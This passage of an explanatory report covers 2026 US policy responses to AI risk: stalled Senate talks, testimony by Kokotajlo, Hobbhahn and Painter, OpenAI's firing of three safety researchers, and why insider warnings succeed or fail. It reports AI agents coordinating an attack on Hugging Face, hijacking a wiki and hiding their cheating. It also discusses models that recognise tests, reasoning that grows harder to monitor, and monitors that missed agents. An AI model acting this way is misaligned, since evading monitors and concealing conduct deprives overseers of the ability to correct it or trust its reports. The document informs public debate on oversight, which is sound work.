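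The parties disagreed over whether to override state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, who was not part of the negotiations, opposed overriding them if the federal standard was weak, and wanted independent testing of models. By 11 September, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) was predicting a "rocky road". Thune said on 15 September that he would see whether the bill got "any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote.

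Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass his own kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a long debate but fails if a single senator objects. His bill would leave companies in control of the switch. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he said that passing a broader AI bill before the elections would be "impossible". Cruz blocked a Democratic AI bill that autumn.

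On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated that the parties had not agreed, and that his committee could not consider a bill until the "lame duck", the weeks between the elections and the new Congress. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* later relayed a report by Punchbowl News that disagreements with Anthropic had held up the agreement. If that is right, Anthropic helped to delay Congress's response to an alarm its own researchers had raised. It could have had a defensible reason, since a weak federal law that cancelled stronger state laws might leave the public less protected.

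### The voluntary accord

The White House moved faster than the Senate. Johnson had said on 15 September that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to a meeting. On 29 September, the day Semafor reported the Senate standstill, the heads of several companies signed the voluntary accord on superintelligence. The accord needed no votes and fitted Johnson's view that the companies could police themselves.

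Coxon probably deserves some credit for the accord, because before his post Trump and Johnson had shown little interest in meeting the companies about extinction. But he had complained that companies under competitive pressure could not restrain themselves, and the accord relied on them to do so.

Four days later Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, criticised people who raised the alarm without offering solutions. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted labs to take responsibility for the risks they created, and that the United States would propose a system for it and China to warn each other about AI incidents. That was a modest step towards the international cooperation that lab employees had requested in July. It was also awkward for the administration, because the president had called the danger a hoax.

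### Daniel Kokotajlo's testimony

Daniel Kokotajlo gave the Senate two specific proposals on 30 September, at a hearing on AI agents held by a subcommittee on disaster management. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said Sam Altman had declined an invitation to attend. In his spoken statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo argued that the labs were trying to automate AI research itself. He put the chance of their succeeding by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

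About a thousand agents had formed the group behind the attack on Hugging Face, he said, and a lab that automated its research might run groups hundreds of times larger. Its staff would then be like the directors of a company in which every employee was an AI. They would depend on the AIs' own explanations of what was happening. He feared they would not notice if the AIs were pursuing different goals, and gave three reasons:

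- Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test reveals less about how they will behave elsewhere.
- Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading the reasoning it writes out, but this is becoming less reliable.
- Models are becoming so good at hacking that they might hide the evidence of what they had done.

Other witnesses supported parts of this. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, was asked how soon AI systems would communicate in ways people could not clearly interpret. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that he answered "Minus 12 months", meaning that it had already happened. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the senators that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had joined a shared message board during the July test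 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. He said the agents then spent days trying to hide that they were cheating. Painter's evidence was harder to dismiss than Kokotajlo's forecast because it described something that had happened.

Kokotajlo's first recommendation was much greater transparency. He said that there had been several rogue groups of agents and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's systems. But METR, he said, could investigate only one incident and had only six days on the company's premises. Congress could give investigators a right of access even if senators disagree about the risk of extinction.

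Second, he recommended that labs use much less of their computing power for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for research and development, and suggested 10% as an example. The computing power this freed could serve customers, which would lower prices, or go to safety research.

This would be hard to enforce. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may improve both its safety and its usefulness, so a lab could label much of its ordinary research as safety work. Officials would also need to inspect how companies used their chips. As a partial answer, Kokotajlo suggested watching whether progress towards automated research slowed. But a slowdown would take time to detect, and officials would need the companies' data to measure it.

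### Dan Selsam's statement

Kokotajlo twice quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who works on making models more capable. In the first quotation, Selsam admitted that he barely looked at raw code any more and struggled to engage deeply with the models' explanations of their work. Kokotajlo used this to support the claim that researchers already depend on AI to understand what they are building. In the second, Selsam predicted that models "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not".

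In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, Selsam wrote that he had worked on AI for more than fifteen years and at OpenAI for almost five. He acknowledged that language models still need far more data than people do to learn, and that they learn only superficially after training. He no longer thought these limits made continued progress much safer.

His main concern was evaluation. When a model behaves well in a test, either it has the goals its developers wanted or it has detected the test and is behaving accordingly. Researchers could once tell these apart by using tests the model did not recognise. Selsam thought they were losing this ability, and that future experiments would reveal almost nothing new about how models would act without human control.

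The July attack complicates that conclusion. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during a test, so evaluations can still expose some dangerous behaviour. But Selsam was describing a trend, and the agents' attempts to hide what they had done are consistent with it.

Selsam also disagreed with part of what Kokotajlo wanted. He welcomed proposals for outside oversight and international coordination, but argued that developing frontier models at a more careful pace would not by itself limit the long-term risk enough. Kokotajlo's proposed limit on research computing, a form of pacing, could give researchers more time, but if Selsam is right, they would also need a new way to find out whether their models were safe.

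### The senators' disagreement over China

The hearing did not settle what Congress should do. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems caused, and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked senators to consider strict liability for AI agents that injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the company was careless.

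Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if America did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried about falling behind. Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy. He had a point about rogue agents, but the government could restrict what AI does in public and still help Chinese labs build more powerful models.

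### The New York City Council

On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills from its speaker, Julie Menin. It was the first hearing since 2022 to which the council called all 51 members. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* records more than ten hours of discussion and 106 speakers.

Coxon now told the council that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in extinction. He also gave more detail than he had in September, saying that by the end of his time at Anthropic he was effectively trying to automate his own job. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the code at the labs and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". An inspector could verify a lack of checking, unlike a predicted date for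 extinction.

The council had subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Coxon volunteered, and so probably took more legal risk than they did. Menin invited other employees to come forward, publicly or in confidence (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

Turner described trying to change his company from the inside. Before Google signed a deal with the Pentagon, he sent Demis Hassabis, the head of the lab, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, and Turner said that Google signed while they were still evaluating his proposals. He left in June, after the signing. The deal, he said, contained no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If his account is accurate, his proposals had no effect on the contract.

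Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent representatives, but none could tell the council how large the risk was. A city can regulate some uses of AI within its borders and draw attention to the rest, but it cannot negotiate with China. A federal law that overrode state AI rules would probably override the city's too.

### Waiting for the next Congress

Congress had not passed any of the September proposals by early December. Democrats are preparing to take control of Congress in January 2027, when every unfinished bill will lapse. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said in September that AI should be one of the party's top priorities in the next Congress. Ted Lieu had privately asked the party's House leaders for an AI select committee. The proposal had wide support, but some members feared it would take work from their existing committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, had not decided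 whether to create it.

Control of the committees would let Democrats summon lab executives and bring their own bills to a vote. Most bills would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any that passed.

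## October 2026: OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the week when AI companies signed the White House accord and Daniel Kokotajlo testified to the Senate. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had let in to examine it. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information, while they say they did their jobs under the rules in place at the time.

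### What OpenAI has said

The Wall Street Journal revealed the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three researchers had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026). On 9 October, after the researchers had published a letter in their defence, the company wrote that "a thorough investigation" had established the violations (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

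These statements do not identify the information or who received it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleges a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations but gives no specific reasons.

Press reports differ on what the suspected leak contained. Nolan relays a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert. The difference matters because a model's design could help a rival copy it, while a description of a faulty test environment would mostly embarrass OpenAI. Under the definitions William Saunders proposed in 2024, the design would be a trade secret, which even the right to warn letter says employees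 should protect.

OpenAI also had reason to worry about security. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly bugged a meeting room used by executives. The cases are separate, but after such an allegation a company will look harder at anyone who takes information outside its systems.

### What the researchers have said

On 8 October the three researchers published a four-page letter to the committees and advisers who oversee safety at OpenAI. They gave a different explanation for each dismissal, and only Korbak's fits the common summary that OpenAI fired them for talking to METR.

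Korbak wrote on social media that OpenAI had told him, orally, not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. The company's head of safety said they no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was writing its policies "in real time", and that he made every effort to follow them.

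Balesni was working with other labs on commitments to keep models "monitorable", so that people can still follow their written reasoning. Labs can hardly agree on such commitments without discussing, at least in outline, what they are building. The letter says that he coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Leopold Aschenbrenner offered a similar defence after OpenAI dismissed him for leaking in 2024. But an employee who removes sensitive details has to decide which details are sensitive, and the employer may disagree.

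Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

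Her account is the easiest of the three to check, because OpenAI's systems should have records of her requests to IT, the time she opened the message and her note to the executive. If those records match her account, the episode looks like an IT failure. OpenAI alleges several violations, so it may have other evidence against her, but it has not published any.

In the letter, the three also deny being the source for an article in The Information about a less monitorable design in OpenAI's Astra model. They argue they had no motive because the article undermined their work on industry-wide limits. This argument is weaker than the denial, since bad publicity about the model could also push labs to accept limits. They also say they had no chance to answer another rumour, about a board-level memo, because nobody at OpenAI had asked them about it.

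Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests, but the facts in the letter do not establish that motive. OpenAI's denial and Korbak's account of his dismissal could both be true. The company may have objected to the details he gave METR or the app he used, but not to his telling METR about safety problems.

### The phone checks

OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones. Constantin writes that the company found disappearing messages switched on in the researchers' Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Signal is an encrypted messaging app, and the setting deletes each message from both people's phones after a chosen time.

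Careful people use this setting so that anyone who later steals their phone finds no old messages. A leaker could use it for the same reason, so its use is poor evidence of either caution or guilt. It also destroys the best evidence of what happened, since neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show from a deleted message whether it contained a model design.

Redwood and METR were also the two groups that OpenAI had let in for six days after the attack. If Greenblatt was helping with that inquiry, OpenAI had approved at least some contact with him, and the dispute is about the subject or method of the contact. Otherwise, the researchers would need to point to some other permission.

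OpenAI had a legal reason to object to disappearing messages, whatever their content. In August a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records, and the records they wanted could easily include an employee's messages about the attack. That would justify banning disappearing messages for anyone who worked on the investigation, but it would justify dismissing someone for using them only if OpenAI had made the ban clear beforehand.

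The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that in 2024 OpenAI dismissed Pavel Izmailov, who had spent some time on the safety team, as well as Aschenbrenner. With the three dismissed in 2026, that makes at least five people with experience in safety work. The number looks suspicious, but showing that OpenAI treats safety staff more harshly than others would require figures on how many other employees it has dismissed for leaks. Safety researchers also have more reason than most to talk to outsiders, so they might be dismissed for leaks more often even if OpenAI treated all staff the same.

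### Staff whose job is to talk to outsiders

An outside evaluator depends on company employees to answer questions, and many of the answers will be confidential. As METR's contact, Korbak almost certainly passed on facts that OpenAI had not published. Constantin reports that the researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. They presumably mean that they never did so without permission, in which case the disagreement is about how far the permission went.

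Suppose an evaluator has six days at a lab. On the fourth evening, she asks her contact whether the agents that escaped ran on a new design that hides part of their reasoning. The answer might explain why the lab's monitors missed them, but the design is one of the lab's most valuable secrets. If the contact waits a day for a lawyer's approval, she loses half her remaining time. If he refuses, she may blame the wrong cause in her report. If he answers and a manager objects a month later, he has no written proof that he was allowed to answer.

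Labs cannot give such a contact unlimited discretion, because METR works with more than one lab and a careless remark could reach a competitor. But a lab that approves every answer in advance can steer an inquiry into its own failures. Outsiders have reason to worry about this at OpenAI. According to Nolan, the company reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed it only after independent researchers had found out.

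More employees will probably be in Korbak's position. In September Anthropic said it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to limit METR's access or end its work. They asked the company to keep Altman's promise and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

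### Agreements that could set the limits

The obvious place to start is the contract between a lab and an evaluator. It could list what the evaluator may have access to, such as incident logs, monitoring alerts and interviews with named staff, and what remains off limits, such as model weights and training methods. The evaluator would promise confidentiality. The lab would have a few days to check the report for secrets before publication, but no right to change its conclusions.

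That contract would bind two organisations but might still leave the employee between them exposed. He would need his own written permission, which could fit on a page. It could state which subjects he may discuss without asking, name a lawyer who must answer any other question within a few hours, and specify a messaging channel that keeps a copy for both sides. The lab would promise not to punish honest mistakes if he stayed within those limits. If Korbak had had such a document, he would have known whether he could use disappearing messages, and both sides could have checked his messages against it.

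A statute would give staff more security than a lab's own policies, which the lab can rewrite. American securities law already forbids company officers from misleading or coercing the accountants who audit the company's books. A legislature could write a similar rule for safety evaluators, and also protect employees who report dangers to them.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. His objection is reasonable for such groups in general, because protection would let an employee give a lab's secrets to anyone who set one up. It is much weaker if the law protects only disclosures to evaluators whom the lab has already admitted under a contract. Even this narrower rule might discourage a lab from admitting evaluators, because its staff could speak freely to them.

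### Whether SB 53 would protect them

On the facts reported so far, the law probably does not protect the three researchers. METR and Redwood are private organisations, and California's SB 53 does not protect employees who disclose information to them. Bullock reached the same conclusion about the state's whistleblower law in general, though he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets would not help the researchers either.

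A successful claim would have to rest on something the researchers told a manager, a colleague with the power to act, or an official. Balesni has the most promising facts, because the letter says he was discussing monitorability with executives and board members. He would need to show that he warned them, with reasonable cause, of a specific catastrophic danger or of a breach of OpenAI's duties under SB 53. A warning that a particular model could hide its preparations for a huge cyberattack might be specific enough, but an argument that the whole industry should keep its models readable would be too general.

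Their jobs should be less of a problem, because a court would probably accept that all three were responsible for assessing or managing the relevant risks. Korbak helped investigate an incident, and Balesni tested whether models pursued goals their developers had not intended. Wang co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The cause of the dismissals would be harder to establish. The letter of 8 October cannot have been the warning that led to them, because OpenAI had already fired the researchers who wrote it. Anyone who had given an earlier warning would have to show that it probably contributed to the decision. OpenAI could reply that discussing risks with executives was ordinary work, and that the phone checks and the opened email gave it independent reasons for the dismissals. The burden of proof would then be on the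 company, and its treatment of other staff would be important evidence. Its case would be much weaker if colleagues had used disappearing messages with METR and kept their jobs.

The researchers' public defence also does not fit well with a whistleblower claim. A whistleblower typically admits to disclosing something and argues that the danger justified it, whereas these three say they acted within the scope of their jobs. That is a good answer to an accusation of misconduct, but at-will employment usually lets a company dismiss someone over a mistaken accusation, so the researchers might be right about the facts and still lose in court.

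### Fear among the remaining staff

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals, and OpenAI's statements about them, had left former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. Forlini reported that Wang told those who remained that "you could be next, without being told why". The three have an interest in saying this, and they were describing a workplace they had left the week before.

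Their explanation is still plausible. Employees who know only that three colleagues lost their jobs for mishandling "sensitive information" may stop talking to evaluators altogether, whereas if they knew that model designs were off limits, they could talk freely about everything else. OpenAI answered the letter with both its public statement and a memo to staff, so employees may understand the limits better than outsiders do.

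Some staff were already nervous before October 2026. A year earlier, Joshua Achiam had said that he might be risking his career by criticising the company's subpoenas, so a survey taken now would also pick up older fears. METR could provide better evidence by comparing how quickly and fully OpenAI's staff answered its questions before and after the dismissals. The effect might well be subtle. Employees who began asking for every question in writing and copying in a lawyer would still be cooperating, but an evaluator with six days would learn less.

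### The letter from House Democrats

As soon as the news broke, Representative Greg Casar wrote that it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers". The public did not yet know what the three had shared or with whom. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who contrasted Altman's calls for a slowdown with the dismissal of "the very people hired to keep us safe".

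*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) uses the case to argue that self-policing is dangerous. Karl Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he was unlikely to side with OpenAI, but his argument does not depend on the researchers being innocent. The White House accord relied on companies' internal controls. If a company dismisses the people who run those controls and keeps its reasons secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it has removed a leaker or a critic.

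On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the "apparent whistleblowers". According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, who had received it and why that was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had spoken to safety groups or oversight bodies. The lawmakers acknowledged OpenAI's position that it had dismissed the three over information rules, and gave the company until 13 November to reply.

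The Democrats also wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI could reasonably object to wording that broad, because a model's design can be both safety information and a trade secret. It would have much less excuse for refusing a promise that covered only honest disclosures to evaluators it had invited.

Casar had reason to expect an incomplete answer. On 10 August, he had led dozens of members in writing to OpenAI and Anthropic about their security lapses. Both companies replied with some information, but neither was as transparent as he had asked, according to his *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). He could not force either company to disclose more, but from January 2027 a committee with a Democratic majority could subpoena OpenAI's records of the dismissals.

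California may get to them sooner. It sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack three days after Casar's deadline. The case is not about the dismissals, but Korbak, who dealt with METR during the inquiry into the attack, would be an obvious witness.

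## Why some interventions changed policy and others did not

After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, twenty members of Congress wrote a letter, but no rule changed. Most interventions by AI insiders have ended similarly, with attention or a change the company chose to make. The table compares fourteen cases, including the atomic scientists' two attempts in 1945. A dash means that none is publicly known.

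| Case | Route | Cost to speakers | Documents offered | Serving staff in support | Specific demand | Bill or decision pending | Organised opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists, summer 1945 | Secret report, petition | Unclear | – | Yes | No use without warning | Yes, nearly settled | Army | None |
| Atomic scientists, autumn 1945 | Lobbying | Unclear | – | Yes | Stop the May-Johnson bill | Yes | Army | Binding law |
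| Google staff on Maven, 2018 | Staff letter | About a dozen quit | – | Over 4,000 | End the contract | Contract renewal | – | Company change; pledge dropped in 2025 |
| Hinton, 2023 | Resignation | Little | – | Weeks later | – | – | – | Attention |
| Leike, 2024 | Resignation | His job | – | Altman agreed | – | – | – | Attention |
| OpenAI exit contracts, 2024 | Leak to the press | Kokotajlo risked $1.7m | Yes | Altman admitted the terms | Drop the terms | – | – | Company change |
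| Right to warn letter, 2024 | Open letter | Fear of retaliation | – | Five, four of them anonymous | Four principles | – | – | Attention |
| Support for SB 1047, 2024 | Letters | Career risk | – | Yes | Sign the bill | Yes | Strong | Veto |
| OpenAI restructuring, 2025 | Letter to two states | Perhaps equity value | – | – | Keep nonprofit control | Yes | OpenAI | Binding terms |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Resignation | His job | – | – | – | – | – | Brief attention |
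| Anthropic's lawsuits, 2026 | Court brief | Some career risk | – | Over 30 | Lift the blacklisting | Yes | Government | Conflicting rulings |
| Monitoring at OpenAI, 2026 | Internal messages | – | Seen after the attack | Two | Better monitoring | – | Executives | Company change, after the attack |
| Pacing letter, July 2026 | Open letter | Little | – | 1,134 | Broad | – | – | Attention |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Resignation | Unvested equity | – | Three | – | Several bills | Party leaders | Attention; voluntary accord |

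Only the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and OpenAI's terms with Delaware and California were binding. Ifeoma Ozoma's campaign against gag clauses also produced a law, but it began at Pinterest, which is not an AI lab.

### Reach and sacrifice

The number of people who see a warning is a poor guide to what governments do about it. Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post in 2024, roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's letter and more than 100 million for Jacob Coxon's, but none of the three had led to a statute by early December 2026. Neither California's SB 53 nor OpenAI's terms with the two states resulted from a viral post.

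The reach of Coxon's post drew attention, and within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". It is too early to say that the post failed, because Coxon resigned only three months ago, and SB 53 became law 19 months after Scott Wiener introduced its predecessor.

How much researchers sacrificed does not explain the results much better. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $1.7 million, and OpenAI changed its contracts. But Geoffrey Hinton gave up little, and a prime minister still quoted the statement he had signed. Giving up money is good evidence that someone believes their forecast, but the forecast can still be wrong.

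### Documents and confirmation

Documents were decisive in the dispute over OpenAI's exit contracts. But documents can only prove what a company has already done or written, and there are no records of a catastrophe that has not happened. This may be why the best-documented complaint against an AI lab concerned contracts rather than the risk of extinction.

Confirmation from current employees has a similar limit. By confirming Coxon's account, his former colleagues made it harder to dismiss, but they did not give senators a proposal to vote on.

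### A decision that somebody had to make

The successful campaigns mostly targeted a specific pending decision. The atomic scientists fought the May-Johnson bill, Google's staff opposed a contract that was up for renewal, and OpenAI's former employees appealed to two attorneys general who could block a restructuring. This pattern is partly true by definition, since no law can pass without a bill. Targeting a pending decision is also not enough, because SB 1047's supporters had a bill and a specific request, and they lost.

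Allies and opponents help explain the defeat of SB 1047. The physicists of 1945 had allies in civic groups and inside the government, whereas three large AI companies, business groups and many start-up founders opposed SB 1047. California's governor vetoed it but later signed SB 53, which required less of the companies.

A bill that already exists can also make a warning look more influential than it was. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a proposal to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The article appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and almost seven weeks before Coxon resigned.

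Coxon's post cannot have prompted the ban on superintelligence proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, though this case is even easier to misread because Sanders promised the ban in reply to the post. Coxon posted on 8 September, but Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reported on 4 September that Sanders and Casar had already announced the ban. The post did give Sanders a good occasion to promote it.

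### Timing and the anger over data centres

When Coxon spoke, the public had already turned against the AI industry's data centres. According to Lichtenberg, three organisations that track opinion on data centres found that public opinion shifted in February and March 2026, from an even three-way split to majority opposition. Sharma resigned on 9 February, when the shift had barely begun. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In other polls, at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area.

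Voters acted on these views in November, when data centres lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over the centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress.

The problem with timing as an explanation is that these voters were mostly worried about something else. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among their main concerns. People who fear higher electricity bills do not necessarily want a limit on superintelligence, and Congress responded to the narrower concerns. In the week of Coxon's post, Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson was preparing a floor vote on a narrow data-centre bill but gave no sign of planning one on a broader AI bill. Late that month,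 News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that the only action Congress could plausibly take before the elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

The backlash probably made people more willing to believe the worst of AI companies, which would have helped Coxon's post spread. It may also have restrained the labs more directly than any insider has. Lichtenberg cites a count of at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. But companies can build elsewhere, so nobody knows how much computing power they lost.

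### How a warning can feed on itself

An availability cascade may also explain the speed of the reaction in September 2026. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a belief can spread because it is already spreading. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Each person who repeats a warning makes it easier for others to recall, so it seems more plausible and more people repeat it.

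People join this "availability cascade" for two reasons. Some know little about the subject and reasonably assume that other people know more. Others have private doubts but go along with the apparent consensus to win approval or avoid criticism.

Suppose an aide reads Coxon's post, studies the evidence and tells her senator that the danger is real. An aide in a second office has doubts, but assumes the first office is alarmed because it has good information. A third aide sees two worried offices and trusts them over his own judgement. A fourth thinks the fear is exaggerated, but keeps quiet because voters are frightened. Four offices now appear to agree, although only one of them acted on the evidence.

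The other three aides would have behaved the same way if the first had been wrong, so a cascade can amplify a false warning as easily as a true one. Coxon's 100 million views are therefore not evidence for or against his claim.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". The term covers both an insider who times a resignation for the greatest publicity and a company that publicises the cost of a proposed law. It is neutral, since such campaigns sometimes do good by "overcoming public torpor" about a neglected problem and sometimes cause expensive mistakes. Kuran and Sunstein's examples of mistakes include the scare over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples.

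People who know a lot about a subject are less likely to adopt a view just because others hold it. That makes the agreement of a senior researcher such as Evan Hubinger better evidence than a million reposts. But cascades can also occur within a small group, and researchers who work together, read the same forums and value one another's respect may have come to agree that way. An outsider would need to see their reasons, not just count how many agree.

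Kuran and Sunstein's remedies include protecting civil servants from sudden public demands and creating a public database of scientific evidence about risks. Much of the evidence such a database would need on AI is inside the labs.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Economists have studied a larger set of disclosures in other industries. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept only those against large American companies and removed cases that looked frivolous, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each one.

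Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that companies' own boards or managers did not reveal, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. The employee figure is far below the 40% that Ganz and Koch cite for whistleblowers, but Dyck and colleagues studied only large frauds that became public, and credited only whoever set off the exposure. For example, they credited a newspaper with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the Enron whistleblower. By the same test, much of the credit for September's AI bills would go to the attack on Hugging Face.

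Money seems to encourage employees to come forward. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. The law applies especially to healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues accounted for regulation and the number of management layers in each company. Rewards did not appear to attract baseless claims, since a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in healthcare than elsewhere.

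Successful whistleblowers in the sample collected $46.7 million on average, though that average comes from only three settled cases. But in 82% of cases with a named employee, that person reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave employees in 2002 increased whistleblowing. Their data end in 2004, so the law had little time to work, but the result gives legislators reason to doubt that protection alone will produce more reports. Rewards may also discourage wrongdoing. According to Chicago Booth, Lee later found that accounting fraud became less likely at companies exposed to state laws with similar rewards, and that their auditors' fees tended to fall by 5%.

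These findings apply only partly to AI, because many warnings about AI are forecasts rather than reports of a loss that a court can measure. Dyck and colleagues also could not observe frauds that nobody caught or that companies quietly corrected after an internal report. Stubben and Welch's research on hotlines suggests that such corrections may be common.

### What a reward scheme for AI would need

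Congress would first have to decide what conduct whistleblowers should be rewarded for reporting. The False Claims Act rewards them when the government recovers money, but a lab that lawfully releases a dangerous model owes the government nothing. A scheme could start with conduct that investigators can check, such as failing to disclose incidents or making false statements about safety tests.

The reward would also have to be large enough to make up for the risk of never working at a leading lab again. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, so a 15 to 30% share would be worth at most $150,000 to $300,000, or roughly three to six months' pay for the median engineer at Anthropic. Congress could raise the penalties or pay whistleblowers from a separate fund.

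A separate fund would also avoid encouraging employees to delay their reports. If the reward grows with the penalty, and the penalty grows with the damage, an employee may gain by waiting. A fixed payment for the first confirmed report of a skipped safety test would reward reporting quickly.

The government would need technical staff who could examine a model confidentially to judge whether a report was accurate. The scheme would also need a rule for safety researchers, whose job is to find dangerous behaviour. It could pay them only if the company had received their findings and then hidden or misreported them. Without such a limit, managers might stop giving safety teams sensitive information.

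### How warnings can backfire

A dated prediction can damage the person who made it if the date passes and nothing has happened. This has not been tested yet, because the best-known forecasts have not expired. The three years in William Saunders's forecast end in September 2027, and Kokotajlo put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. If it has not happened by then, opponents may quote his forecast as a false alarm, although a 50% forecast is not refuted when the event fails to happen. Giving a date exposes a forecaster to that attack, but it also lets other people check the forecast.

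Resignations can leave a lab with fewer people who care about safety. The departures are well documented, especially those from OpenAI in 2024, but the evidence that they made the company less safe is much weaker. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring, and Alex Turner at Google, objected internally, reportedly without success. A larger group might have succeeded, but nobody can test that.

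Leaks may lead companies to restrict what their staff know and whom they talk to. OpenAI dismissed staff over suspected leaks in 2024 and 2026. No published figures show whether labs now share less with their own researchers, and some labs have promised outside evaluators more access.

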